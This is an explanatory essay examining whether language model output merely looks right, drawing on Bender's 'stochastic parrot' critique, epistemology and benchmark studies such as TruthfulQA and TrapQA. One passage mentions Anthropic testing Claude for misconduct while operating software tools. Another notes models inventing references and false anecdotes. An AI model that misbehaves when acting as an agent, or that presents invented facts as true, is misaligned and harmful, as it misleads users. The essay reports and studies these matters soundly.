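# Whether language models produce answers that only look right, and whether that differs from being right

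## What is meant by saying that a language model's output only looks right?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. People use chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions, write software and summarise documents. Critics object that the output only looks right. They say the model strings together whatever sounds plausible, and that its sentences are true only by luck. Some defenders reply that this description is years out of date, while others accept it but deny that much follows from it.

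An output is *plausible* if a competent reader would accept it without checking, and *correct* if it is true or does what the user asked for. Many sentences are both, so the claim that a language model's output only looks right has to be about how the model comes to produce the correct ones.

### How an assistant is made, and how it produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "cat" is probably one token and "unfathomable" several. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(next token | tokens so far). These probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" will get most of the probability, with a little left for "a" or "located".

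To turn a model's list of probabilities into text, the surrounding software picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer sequence. This is called sampling. An operator can sharpen the distribution, so that the most probable token is nearly always picked, or flatten it, so that less probable tokens are picked more often. Sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days.

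The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a very large body of text. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and the best-known of the critics, puts its size at trillions of words in her lecture slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024). At each position in this text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually appears there.

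The February 2026 essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates this with the Gettysburg Address, where the model gets "Four score and" and the hidden word is "seven". The essay describes the results as going into a "statistical word ledger". That description fits the older n-gram model, which predicted each word from the few words before it by counting how often such runs occurred. A modern model has no ledger and uses the same parameters for every sequence, so it still produces probabilities for the next word when given a sequence nobody has written before, such as the essay's own "What is a splurge minus a gibbons?"

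What comes out of pretraining is a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by some mixture of three methods.

- Training on examples continues the same procedure on conversations in which an assistant does what the user asks.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and training raises the probability of answers that this second model scores highly.
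- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model produce attempts at problems with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass a test suite, and raises the probability of the attempts that pass.

Models now produce much of the training material. Anthropic has its model Claude write training conversations and rank possible responses, based on a written description of the character Claude is meant to have.

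### Is an assistant still a next-token predictor?

The journalist Kelsey Piper showed the difference between a base model and a trained assistant in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She installed the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence instead of answering it, adding that this man was "the first president ever to resign under fire" and had gone to Congress in 1887. (The president in 1880 was Rutherford B. Hayes, and no president resigned before 1974.) When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, the model produced text about a Mrs. Taylor and a letter of 1881. A current assistant, given the same instruction, attempted the task and wrote a poor poem that named Hayes.

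Piper explains that in ordinary text a question is not usually followed by its answer, so a program that only continues text will not necessarily supply one. That is right as far as it goes, but the demonstration does not isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 is also small and old, and Piper herself calls it a very weak text predictor. A stronger base model does better when the text has a suitable layout. In 2020, two researchers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, a prompt about a Russian mercenary group, and it continued in question-and-answer form, including a fluent biography of the group's leader. So a base model can produce answers, but it does not reliably treat whatever a user types as a request.

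Piper was criticizing a 2025 essay in The Atlantic by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that these systems work by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper called this false of ChatGPT and its competitors because prediction is only the first step in making them. A reader replied beneath her essay that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that post-training and the hidden instructions that companies place around a user's text both shift the distribution, but that nearly all the information was already in the base model. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten, attributed the disagreement to a confusion of levels.

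Part of the dispute is certainly about the term "next-token predictor". However it was trained, a language model assistant takes in a sequence and outputs a probability for each possible next token. If the term means only that, it is accurate, but we can't infer from it how good the answers are, because a machine that never produced a falsehood could work in exactly the same way. The word "predict" also changes meaning between training stages. In pretraining, the probability is a forecast of what the author of a real text wrote next. Reinforcement learning has no such author, and a token's probability reflects, in part, how well answers containing it have scored.

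One of Piper's arguments fails because of the same ambiguity. Users can get surprising, unpredictable English from an assistant by asking for it, and she asks how a machine for likely tokens could produce unlikely ones. The odd words are unlikely in English at large but quite likely after a request for odd words, so the software is still sampling from the model's distribution when it produces them.

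Piper and the commenter disagree substantively about what the later stages changed. Piper credits them with almost all of the intelligent behaviour people see, while the commenter credits the base model with almost all of the information. The volume of training data supports the commenter. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alpaca, an early set of training examples for these later stages, had about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a large set from 2025, had about 10 billion. Even the larger set is one percent or less of the size of the pretraining data, which runs to trillions of words.

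A small amount of training can have a large effect, though. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a very different test, where it faced such dilemmas itself while operating software tools. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but the result fits its statement in *Claude's Constitution* that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Piper and her critic may well both be right, then, if most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and most of its conduct from later training.

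None of this settles whether the answers are any truer. Piper replaces "next-token predictor" with a description of the model as a machine that identifies the response its creators will approve of most. She thinks this is far more accurate, and it probably is, but a critic can accept it and still say that the answers only look right, because a response can be likely or approved of without being true. Bender had already done so in her 2024 slides, which describe chatbot output as plausible continuations of the input that are also likely to score well with human raters. Her description covers the first two methods of post-training but not the third, where the reward comes from an automatic check instead of anyone's approval.

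### Where the charge comes from

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team when she and her colleagues wrote the paper in late 2020. After a dispute over it, she was no longer at the company when it appeared in March 2021. Most of the paper deals with the environmental impact of large models, the biases in their training text and the lack of documentation for that text. The phrase appears in a section on why readers take machine-generated text to mean something.

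"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that people in conversation each work out what the other believes and intends. Readers do this too, even with strangers, by building a partial picture of the writer and using it to interpret the words. They do the same with fluent machine text, although the paper holds that no intention to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind it. It reasons that language models are trained only on the form of language, the strings, whereas a language pairs forms with meanings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. The paper therefore defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

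The worry in 2021 was that nobody was accountable for what a language model wrote. This passage does not discuss how often the output is true. It comes closest in a footnote on systems that steer a model's output towards a chosen topic or style. According to the footnote, such steering is not an intention to communicate, and one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

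In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview held in October 2024, Bender recalls that in late 2020 language models mostly served as parts of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, one component proposes several word sequences that would fit a recording, and the language model ranks them by how much they resemble its training text. Plausibility is the right criterion there because the information comes from the speaker. When the same kind of model generates text by itself, no speaker supplies the information. Elsewhere, Bender describes this as a change from asking which string is more plausible to asking what word comes next.

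In the 2024 interview, Bender extends the charge to truth. She objects to the term "hallucination", the usual name for plausible but false output presented as fact, partly because it suggests that the machine is mostly right and occasionally slips. In her view it is always working with "what's a likely next word", and if the result happens to be true or useful, "that's by chance". She repeated the point three weeks later in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in California. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told the audience that they might as well consult a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random replies to questions. In her view, having the system look up relevant documents first would not help, because the output would still be papier-mâché, even if made from good data.

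In the slides for that lecture, Bender imagines a search chatbot that is correct 95% of the time, and calls it arguably more dangerous than one that is correct half the time. The worry is reasonable, because people stop checking a source that is nearly always right. But the example complicates the comparison, since a Magic 8 ball would not get 95% of open questions right. If such a chatbot could still be correct only "by chance", the phrase must refer to how it produces its answers, perhaps meaning that nothing in the process depends on the facts, rather than to how often the answers are correct.

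In May 2026, in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender looked back on five years of watching how people used the phrase "stochastic parrots" on social media. She had already explained what she means by it in the interview with Costello and colleagues. In her view, the phrase is "just a description" of a program that has no inner life, though some people take it as an insult to the models. She thinks it becomes insulting only when someone applies it to a person. "To parrot" means to repeat without understanding, and "stochastic" indicates that the repetition is not word for word.

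No test score could show whether a program has an inner life, so test scores can't settle whether the phrase is true in that sense. They can, however, be evidence for or against the claims made alongside it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues assert that no language understanding takes place when these models do well on comprehension tests, and they cite as proof experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from the test questions to expose what the models had been exploiting. If experiments can support that claim, other experiments can count against it. Researchers can also investigate whether a program contains a model of the world. "Correct by chance" is a claim about how outputs relate to facts, so the way we choose to describe the program can't settle it in advance.

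### The charge as an argument

People seldom set the charge out in full. Put together from the versions above, it runs like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. Training of that kind rewards output that is plausible.
3. So the model's outputs are plausible, and not true.
4. So when an output is correct, it is correct by accident.
5. So the model is not intelligent, or at any rate nothing built this way can become generally intelligent.

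Bender's 2024 remarks supply the middle of the argument. Harper's essay goes almost directly from the first step, that the models guess words, to the last, that they are not "smart in any meaningful or recognizably human sense".

Each "so" needs further support. The first step is accurate for pretraining but incomplete for an assistant, as Piper's demonstration shows. The second holds only if what is likely in a large body of text is the same as what a careless reader would accept, and the two can differ. In the third, "not true" might mean that the training did not aim at truth or that the outputs are false. The earlier steps support only the first reading, since a plausible sentence can also be true. The fourth is an inference from what a process was trained for to what its successes are worth. The fifth needs the further premise that something whose successes are accidental in this sense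 cannot be intelligent.

One can therefore accept some steps of the argument and reject the rest, and people do. *In defense of stochastic parrots* accepts "stochastic parrot" as a near-perfect description of the models but says they are useful to millions of people. It argues that they should be kept out of schools because their usefulness spares students the effort that learning requires. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reaches the argument's conclusion for a different reason. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, he grants that the models have rich internal representations but thinks reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, so he at one point put the chance that current approaches will fail to reach general intelligence at about 90%.

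The same essay distinguishes seven claims that people may be making when they call a language model a parrot. One is that the model is merely a table of how often tokens follow one another, which was true of n-gram models but is false of current ones. Others include that it has the wrong kind of inner process for reasoning, that its competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar problems, that it cannot revise its beliefs, that it has no goals of its own, and that it lacks some ingredient, such as consciousness, which no computation could supply. The essay objects that critics who lose the argument over one claim can move to another without saying so. This is fair, but it also applies to defenders, who sometimes refute the first claim and assume they have refuted the rest.

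The seventh claim concerns accountability, and it barely depends on the argument above. On this view, giving reasons means answering for them to other people, and a program that nobody holds accountable for what it says doesn't do that, however good its answers. Bender makes a related practical objection in her slides. She argues that even a search chatbot that was always correct would be a bad way to get information, because a finished answer keeps the user from comparing sources and refining the question. Someone could reject steps three, four and five and still agree with her about that.

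## When does looking right differ from being right?

In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but Russell denied that it is knowledge. The man could not tell from one glance whether the clock was working, because a working clock would have shown the same time, but he could have found out by looking again ten minutes later.

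People who call a language model's correct answers accidental are comparing the model to a stopped clock, which shows the correct time twice a day. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what "right" describes. A single reading is *correct* if it gives the time. The clock is *reliable* if its readings are correct across the range of times when people check it. It is *truth-tracking* if its hands would have pointed elsewhere had the time been different.

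A reliable source usually tracks the truth, but not always. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock only when the three o'clock train goes by, and the hands point to three. Every reading is correct, so the clock is perfectly reliable on those occasions, but the hands would still have pointed to three if the train had been late. Conversely, a clock that is always ten minutes fast tracks the time but is never correct.

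The claim that language models' answers only look right can mean different things. If it means that each answer is false, anyone can refute it by asking a model for the capital of France. If it means that models are unreliable, the question is how often they are wrong, which varies by model and subject. If it means that models don't track the truth, counting correct answers can't fully settle it, because a clock stopped at three is right every time for someone who only checks it at three. To test this, we need to change the facts and see whether the output changes, or examine the model's internals.

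Some of the facts are in the user's request, such as the numbers in a sum, and are easy to change. Facts about the world reach the model only through text. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would have been full of references to Lyon as the capital, and a model trained on it would very probably name Lyon when asked for the capital. If France moves its capital next week, an existing model that cannot look things up will still answer "Paris". On such questions it resembles a printed encyclopedia, which depends on the facts up to the day of printing but is unaffected by later changes.

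### What knowledge adds to a true opinion

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to Larisa and another who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Both will get their companions there, so right opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always succeed and the man with right opinion only sometimes. Socrates answers that someone who always has the right opinion will always be right. Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more.

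Socrates replies by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions do a great deal of good while they stay, he says, but they tend not to stay long. "Causal reasoning" ties them down and turns them into knowledge.

For a person who only wants to reach Larisa today, a correct answer from a chat assistant is as good as an expert's. But if a confident stranger says that the road goes the other way, or a bridge is down and the party needs another route, a guide who has worked out why this is the road can cope, while one who merely has the right opinion may not. We can therefore apply Plato's distinction between knowledge and right opinion to a language model by changing the circumstances and checking whether its answers stay correct.

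Later in the dialogue, Socrates compares successful statesmen to soothsayers, who "utter many a true thing when inspired" but know nothing of what they say. A critic could describe language models the same way. But Socrates does not conclude that such people are right by chance. He sets chance events aside because nobody's guidance brings them about, and he says that true opinion, like knowledge, can guide people rightly. A critic who shows that a model lacks knowledge would still need a further argument to show that its correct answers are luck.

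### Luck and reliability

In a 1963 paper, Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and well supported, but his evidence has nothing to do with why it is true.

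In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as good eyesight, and not if it comes from one that doesn't, such as wishful thinking. On this view, known as reliabilism, the believer need not be able to explain why the process works. Goldman was writing about believers, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but one can ask how often any source of sentences is right.

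Critics of reliabilism point out that it is hard to say which process should be judged reliable, which they call the generality problem. A model asked about an obscure medieval treaty is answering a question, a history question, and a question that its training text may have covered in only two sentences. Its success rate could be very different for each of these categories, so calling a language model reliable is uninformative unless one specifies the range of cases.

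Goldman described a related problem in 1976. Henry is driving through a district that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché copies of barns. He happens to look at a real barn and correctly believes it is one, but he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Most people hesitate to say that he knows he is looking at a barn, even though his eyesight is as good as ever and is reliable almost everywhere else.

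### Are correct outputs correct "just by chance"?

Bender told her audience that correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball. We can test the comparison literally by working out how often the toy would be right. It has twenty answers, of which ten mean yes, five mean no and five are evasive. It would be right 37.5% of the time on yes-or-no questions if the true answer was "yes" half the time. It would never be right if asked to name a capital city, while someone picking at random from the world's roughly two hundred capitals would be right about once in two hundred tries.

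In the ordinary sense, a source is right by chance if it does no better than blind guessing, so a source whose error rate stays far below that of guessing on new questions is not right by chance. If the search chatbot that Bender imagined, which is correct 95% of the time, answered 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, it would get about 950 right. A coin would get about 500 right and hardly ever more than 560. If the chatbot did as well on another 1,000 questions written after its makers finished building it, neither luck nor copied-in answers would be a serious explanation.

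The random draw the software uses to pick each token does little to support the remark, if that is what a defender means by it. A model that puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" will answer "Paris" with or without the draw.

A better defence looks at how models arrive at correct answers. Sarah Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, writes that a model's truths and falsehoods alike appear to be "mere accidental by-products" of a system that calculates which word is likely to come next. She explains that truths are common because, on matters like the capital of France, the training text agrees enough that the most probable words are the accurate ones.

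If "accidental" only means that truth was not the purpose of the process, then correct output can be accidental and still be completely reliable, just as an old light bulb reliably gives off heat although its purpose is to give light. Correct output can even depend on the facts. Many of the people who wrote that Paris is the capital of France had consulted a map or lived there, and the model's answer depends, through their text, on what they found out. One could fairly credit those people instead of the model, but the answer would still depend on the facts.

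Bender's remark holds up best when limited to subjects on which a model invents some of its references. A model asked for references may give a real book and an article that doesn't exist, and the two can look equally good. Fisher mentions reports of ChatGPT citing sources that do not exist. A reader who receives a genuine reference on such a subject is in Henry's position, even if the model is right 95% of the time over all subjects. One could reasonably call that reference lucky, unless something in the output, such as an accurate statement of confidence, separates the real references from the invented ones. But Bender's remark was about all correct output, so this defence covers only part of it.

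### Can a program be indifferent to the truth?

Other critics focus more on indifference than on luck. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1986 essay *On Bullshit* gave the word a technical meaning. A bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense pays no attention to the truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of it in order to hide it. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is, without knowing or caring whether that is so. Frankfurt adds, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter always tries to hide what he is up to. Critics can therefore apply the idea to language models while accepting that the models are often right.

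Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the concept of bullshit to language models in the 2024 article from which the Language Log post takes its title. They count any utterance as bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to its truth. Bullshit is *hard* if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and *soft* if not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. As Fisher reconstructs their reasoning, a speaker with no attitude towards the truth is indifferent to it, and a program without mental states has no attitudes at all.

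An April 2026 opinion piece in The Bachelor, a student newspaper at Wabash College, argues that because language models take no interest in anything, all of their output is bullshit, "even if most of it is in fact true".

That argument is too broad, because it also applies to the speaking clock, the telephone service that tells callers the time. The clock has no attitudes, and it produces sentences that are true or false. If having no attitude is enough, the clock produces bullshit even when it gives the correct time. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that engineers built the speaking clock to be accurate and ChatGPT to be convincing. But then their complaint depends on how people made the system rather than on its lack of a mind.

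Some replies hold that the concept of bullshit does not apply to programs at all. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects that Frankfurt was describing agents and a language model isn't one. Fisher similarly worries that indifference may itself be a state of mind, and that even if it is only the lack of one, a mindless system may not be able to *say* anything. Wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees is not telling anybody to be quiet. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues instead that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". It treats bullshit as a way of producing assertions, so any process rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, qualifies.

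Fisher's solution is to define bullshitting by a procedure instead of an attitude. She counts a system as *mindlessly bullshitting* when it answers a request for facts with a statement whose truth it has not first assessed. For example, in October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and photographers. When she tried the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have started checking its output, but other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts, so she concluded that it probably had not. Here too, a single good answer could have come from a system that checks its output or from one that doesn't.

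On Fisher's definition, a system stops bullshitting once it checks its output against a source or passes on what it has retrieved from one, even if the source is bad and the output is false. Bender, by contrast, thinks retrieval leaves the problem unchanged. Fisher's definition is clear but has odd results. It counts a system as bullshitting if it never checks its output, even if it is nearly always right, but not if it checks everything against a crank's website. It is also unclear what counts as assessing. Fisher infers from the next-word procedure that no assessment takes place, but she grants that the later steps of the calculation are opaque, and an assessment could in principle happen there.

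*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with a Bullshit Index, which tracks how loosely a model's claims are tied to its beliefs. The index is high when the two are unrelated. It is low when the claims match the beliefs, and also when they systematically contradict them, because a consistent liar still has to keep track of what he believes is true. The measure doesn't require any intention to deceive, but it does require that the model have something worth calling a belief, which contradicts the argument from missing attitudes. And since the index can differ from model to model, one would have to test a given model to find out whether it is indifferent, rather than deduce it.

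Other replies focus on models' output rather than the process that produces it. In his talk slides *Output first*, Jeremy Wyatt reports three objections that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan made to Hicks and his colleagues in 2025. The first is that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. The second is that comparing models to human bullshitters treats them too much like people. The third is that calling everything they produce bullshit doesn't distinguish their good work from their bad.

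Wyatt illustrates the last objection with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Only the list seems to be bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

Wyatt also borrows a case from the philosopher Florian Cova in which bullshit tracks the truth. A diner in Nice orders the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name depends on what is in the dish, and an experienced customer might work out what it refers to, but it is still bullshit. So a defender of language models can't rebut the charge of bullshit merely by showing that their output depends on the facts.

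Wyatt's proposal matches how people use the word, but it loses the critics' point. A lucky glance at a stopped clock furthers the inquiry into what time it is, so an account based only on outputs can't take the luck into consideration. Wyatt partly makes up for this by separately defining bullshitting as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. This sets a reliability threshold of one half, which Bender's imaginary chatbot, right 95% of the time, would meet if its correct answers were also useful.

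Andrew Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the Frankfurt critique altogether. He argues that it has implausible implications, and that talk of bullshit undermines attempts in education to reduce the harm these tools do. He draws on philosophical accounts of function, including Larry Wright's (1973). For Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

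Applied to a chat assistant, Wright's question is whether correct answers help explain why it is built and trained as it is. The Bachelor considers a related objection, that the makers care about truth even if the models don't, since a model that wasn't reliably right would be of little use. It replies that the people who rate answers tend to prefer confident ones. Both claims are about what training selects for, and neither depends on whether the model has a mind.

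A system without intentions can be indifferent to the truth, but only in the sense that nothing in how it was made or how it runs makes its output depend on what is true. Showing that a language model is indifferent in this way requires examining the model and its training, because this indifference doesn't follow from the model's lack of attitudes.

### What correct answers can reveal about the process

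Checking the stopped clock at other times of day shows that it doesn't work, but Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that in principle even extensive testing might not expose a source that only looks right. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into the hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block held that the machine has no intelligence, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

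Block's argument requires his lookup machine to be possible only in principle, and nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 sequences of 100 words. Even if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^200 would remain, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A real machine can run out of room for a lookup table, and then its correct answers are some evidence about the process that produced them.

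Addition is a clearer example because nobody disputes the answers. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of them. A model that used a trillion parameters only to store these sums would have to fit about eighty million in each parameter. The training text couldn't contain them all either. Even if it had ten trillion tokens and every token were a different worked sum, it would cover only about one pair in eight million.

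Suppose a system is asked to add 1,000 pairs drawn at random, without calling a calculator. If it gets every sum right, it must be computing them. A system that could only look up stored answers would almost certainly have none of these sums, and its best guess at each would have about a one in nine billion chance of being right. A perfect score is also strong evidence that the system's method rarely fails, since a method that failed on one pair in a hundred would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of getting all 1,000 right.

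The system may well use small tables, but using a table column by column and carrying correctly is computing the sum. Children memorize the sums of single digits and learn a rule for carrying, which lets them add numbers of any length. A language model might add in a quite different way, which researchers can study by looking inside it.

Passing this test would show that the system has a general procedure for adding ten-digit numbers, so its correct sums are not accidental, even if it was trained only to predict text. It would not show that the system understands addition, because a pocket calculator would also pass, and a calculator will add a price to a postcode without signalling an error.

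The counting argument also holds only when the answer can be worked out from the question. No procedure can derive a minor composer's birthday from his name, so a model that hasn't retained the date from its training text has to guess, and a guessed date looks just like a remembered one.

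## Does training on text aim at what is likely or at what is true?

Whether a model outputs a guess at the composer's birthday or "I don't know" depends partly on what its training rewarded. Pretraining scores a model with a single formula, the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0 nats for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.61 for 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text. The formula has no term for truth, so the truth can affect the loss only through what people wrote.

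### What the loss rewards

Suppose a thousand passages in the training text contain the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". In 700 of them the next word is "invisible", which is true, and in 300 it is "visible", which is false. Suppose too that nothing earlier in the passages distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives "invisible" a probability of q and "visible" the rest, its average loss is

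L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest, at 0.61 nats, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model that put 99% on the truth would have almost no loss on the 700 true passages but a loss of 4.61 nats on each of the 300 false ones, for an average of 1.39. That is worse than the average of 0.69 for a model that split its probability evenly.

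For any number of possible continuations, the average loss equals the text's unpredictability, called its entropy, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. So pretraining penalises a model for giving true continuations either more or less probability than their frequency in the text.

The share of the model's answers about the Great Wall that are false depends on how the software chooses each token. If it samples from the probabilities, 30% of the answers will be false, as in the text. If it always takes the most probable token, it exaggerates the majority view, whether or not that view is right. Every answer will be true in this case, but if 60% of the passages had contained the falsehood, every answer would be false, while sampling would still give the truth 40% of the time.

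Real passages also contain clues about who wrote them. Suppose half come from careful authors, who write "invisible" 95% of the time, and half from careless ones, who do so 45% of the time. Together they produce the same 70%. A model that can distinguish the two from the preceding sentences will predict 95% for careful authors and 45% for careless ones, and its average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.44 nats. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning what careful authors say and how they sound. Such a model will nearly always give the truth after the opening of an astronomy textbook, but will favour the falsehood after the opening of a credulous blog post.

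Most of the sequences a model has to continue are new, so it can't copy how often each continuation appeared before and has to estimate what a writer would have put. If writers reached the answer by a method, such as adding two numbers, the best way to predict them is usually to use a method that gives the same results. On such questions, the likely answer is also the true one. The two differ where writers are often wrong, where the correct answer is an unusual piece of text, and where the text contains too little information for anyone to learn the fact.

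### Falsehoods that people repeat

When a falsehood is common in the training text, a model that learns the text better may repeat it more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and presents 817 questions written to elicit them, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror," while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

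The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, avoided asserting a falsehood on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. The largest in GPT-Neo/J, a family similar to GPT-3 but with different training text, was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The larger models did better on trivia questions that had the same syntax but did not involve a misconception, which suggests that the form of the questions did not cause their worse results.

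The 58% figure makes GPT-3 look wrong more often than it generally was, because Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on its largest version and dropped those it consistently got right. But the figure is also generous, because "no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt had a large effect on how often GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but not on how often it gave a true and informative answer. The truthful prompt apparently made GPT-3 more evasive rather than better at giving the truth, so signs of a careful author helped it less than the Great Wall example would suggest.

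Lin and colleagues expected that training models to do something other than imitate text would help more than making them larger. Several models released soon afterwards scored higher, though still well below the person. They included InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, and WebGPT, which could search the web.

### When the correct answer is improbable text

On some tasks the request alone determines the correct answer, so what other people have written should not affect a model's answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" here means next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that it would, because pretraining had shaped the models to produce probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting and reversing the order of words.

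In one cipher task, GPT-4 had to shift each letter back by 12 places in the alphabet. The hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This output only looks right, since it is a fluent sentence of about the right length with almost none of the right words. GPT-4 decoded the same message perfectly from a shift of 13 places, which is no harder but appears over a hundred times more often on the internet. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

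Accuracy depended on the probability of the answer as well as that of the task. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing word order, it scored 97% on probable sentences and 53% on improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-4 would fail fairly often, because they wanted to see what made failure more likely. Their results support the critics' view that a model's tendency to produce probable text leads it away from the right answer. But they also show that the request itself strongly affects the output. GPT-4 wrote out an improbable string of words in the correct order 53% of the time, which a system that only produced likely sentences would never have done.

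The same researchers repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, particularly on rare variants of common tasks, but it still answered more accurately when the correct answer was probable text.

### Errors about facts that the model knows

More recently, Hu, Tong and colleagues built TrapQA, a set of trick questions, to test whether models go wrong even when they have the relevant facts (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, July 2026). The larger part has 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that fit two similar people and then adding one fact that rules out one of them. The model has to pick the other. In the paper's hypothetical example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the options are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model that associates relativity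 with Einstein may overlook the "not".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without web search and each with less and with more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini with less reasoning to 37.23% for DeepSeek without reasoning, compared with 50% for random guessing. More reasoning reduced Claude's errors from 23.90% to 6.22% and DeepSeek's to 10.56%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with it.

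Hu and colleagues also asked each model two separate questions about the facts that decided each item. Claude with less reasoning answered both correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. Across all models and settings, between 36% and 80% of errors concerned facts that the model had stated correctly when asked about them separately.

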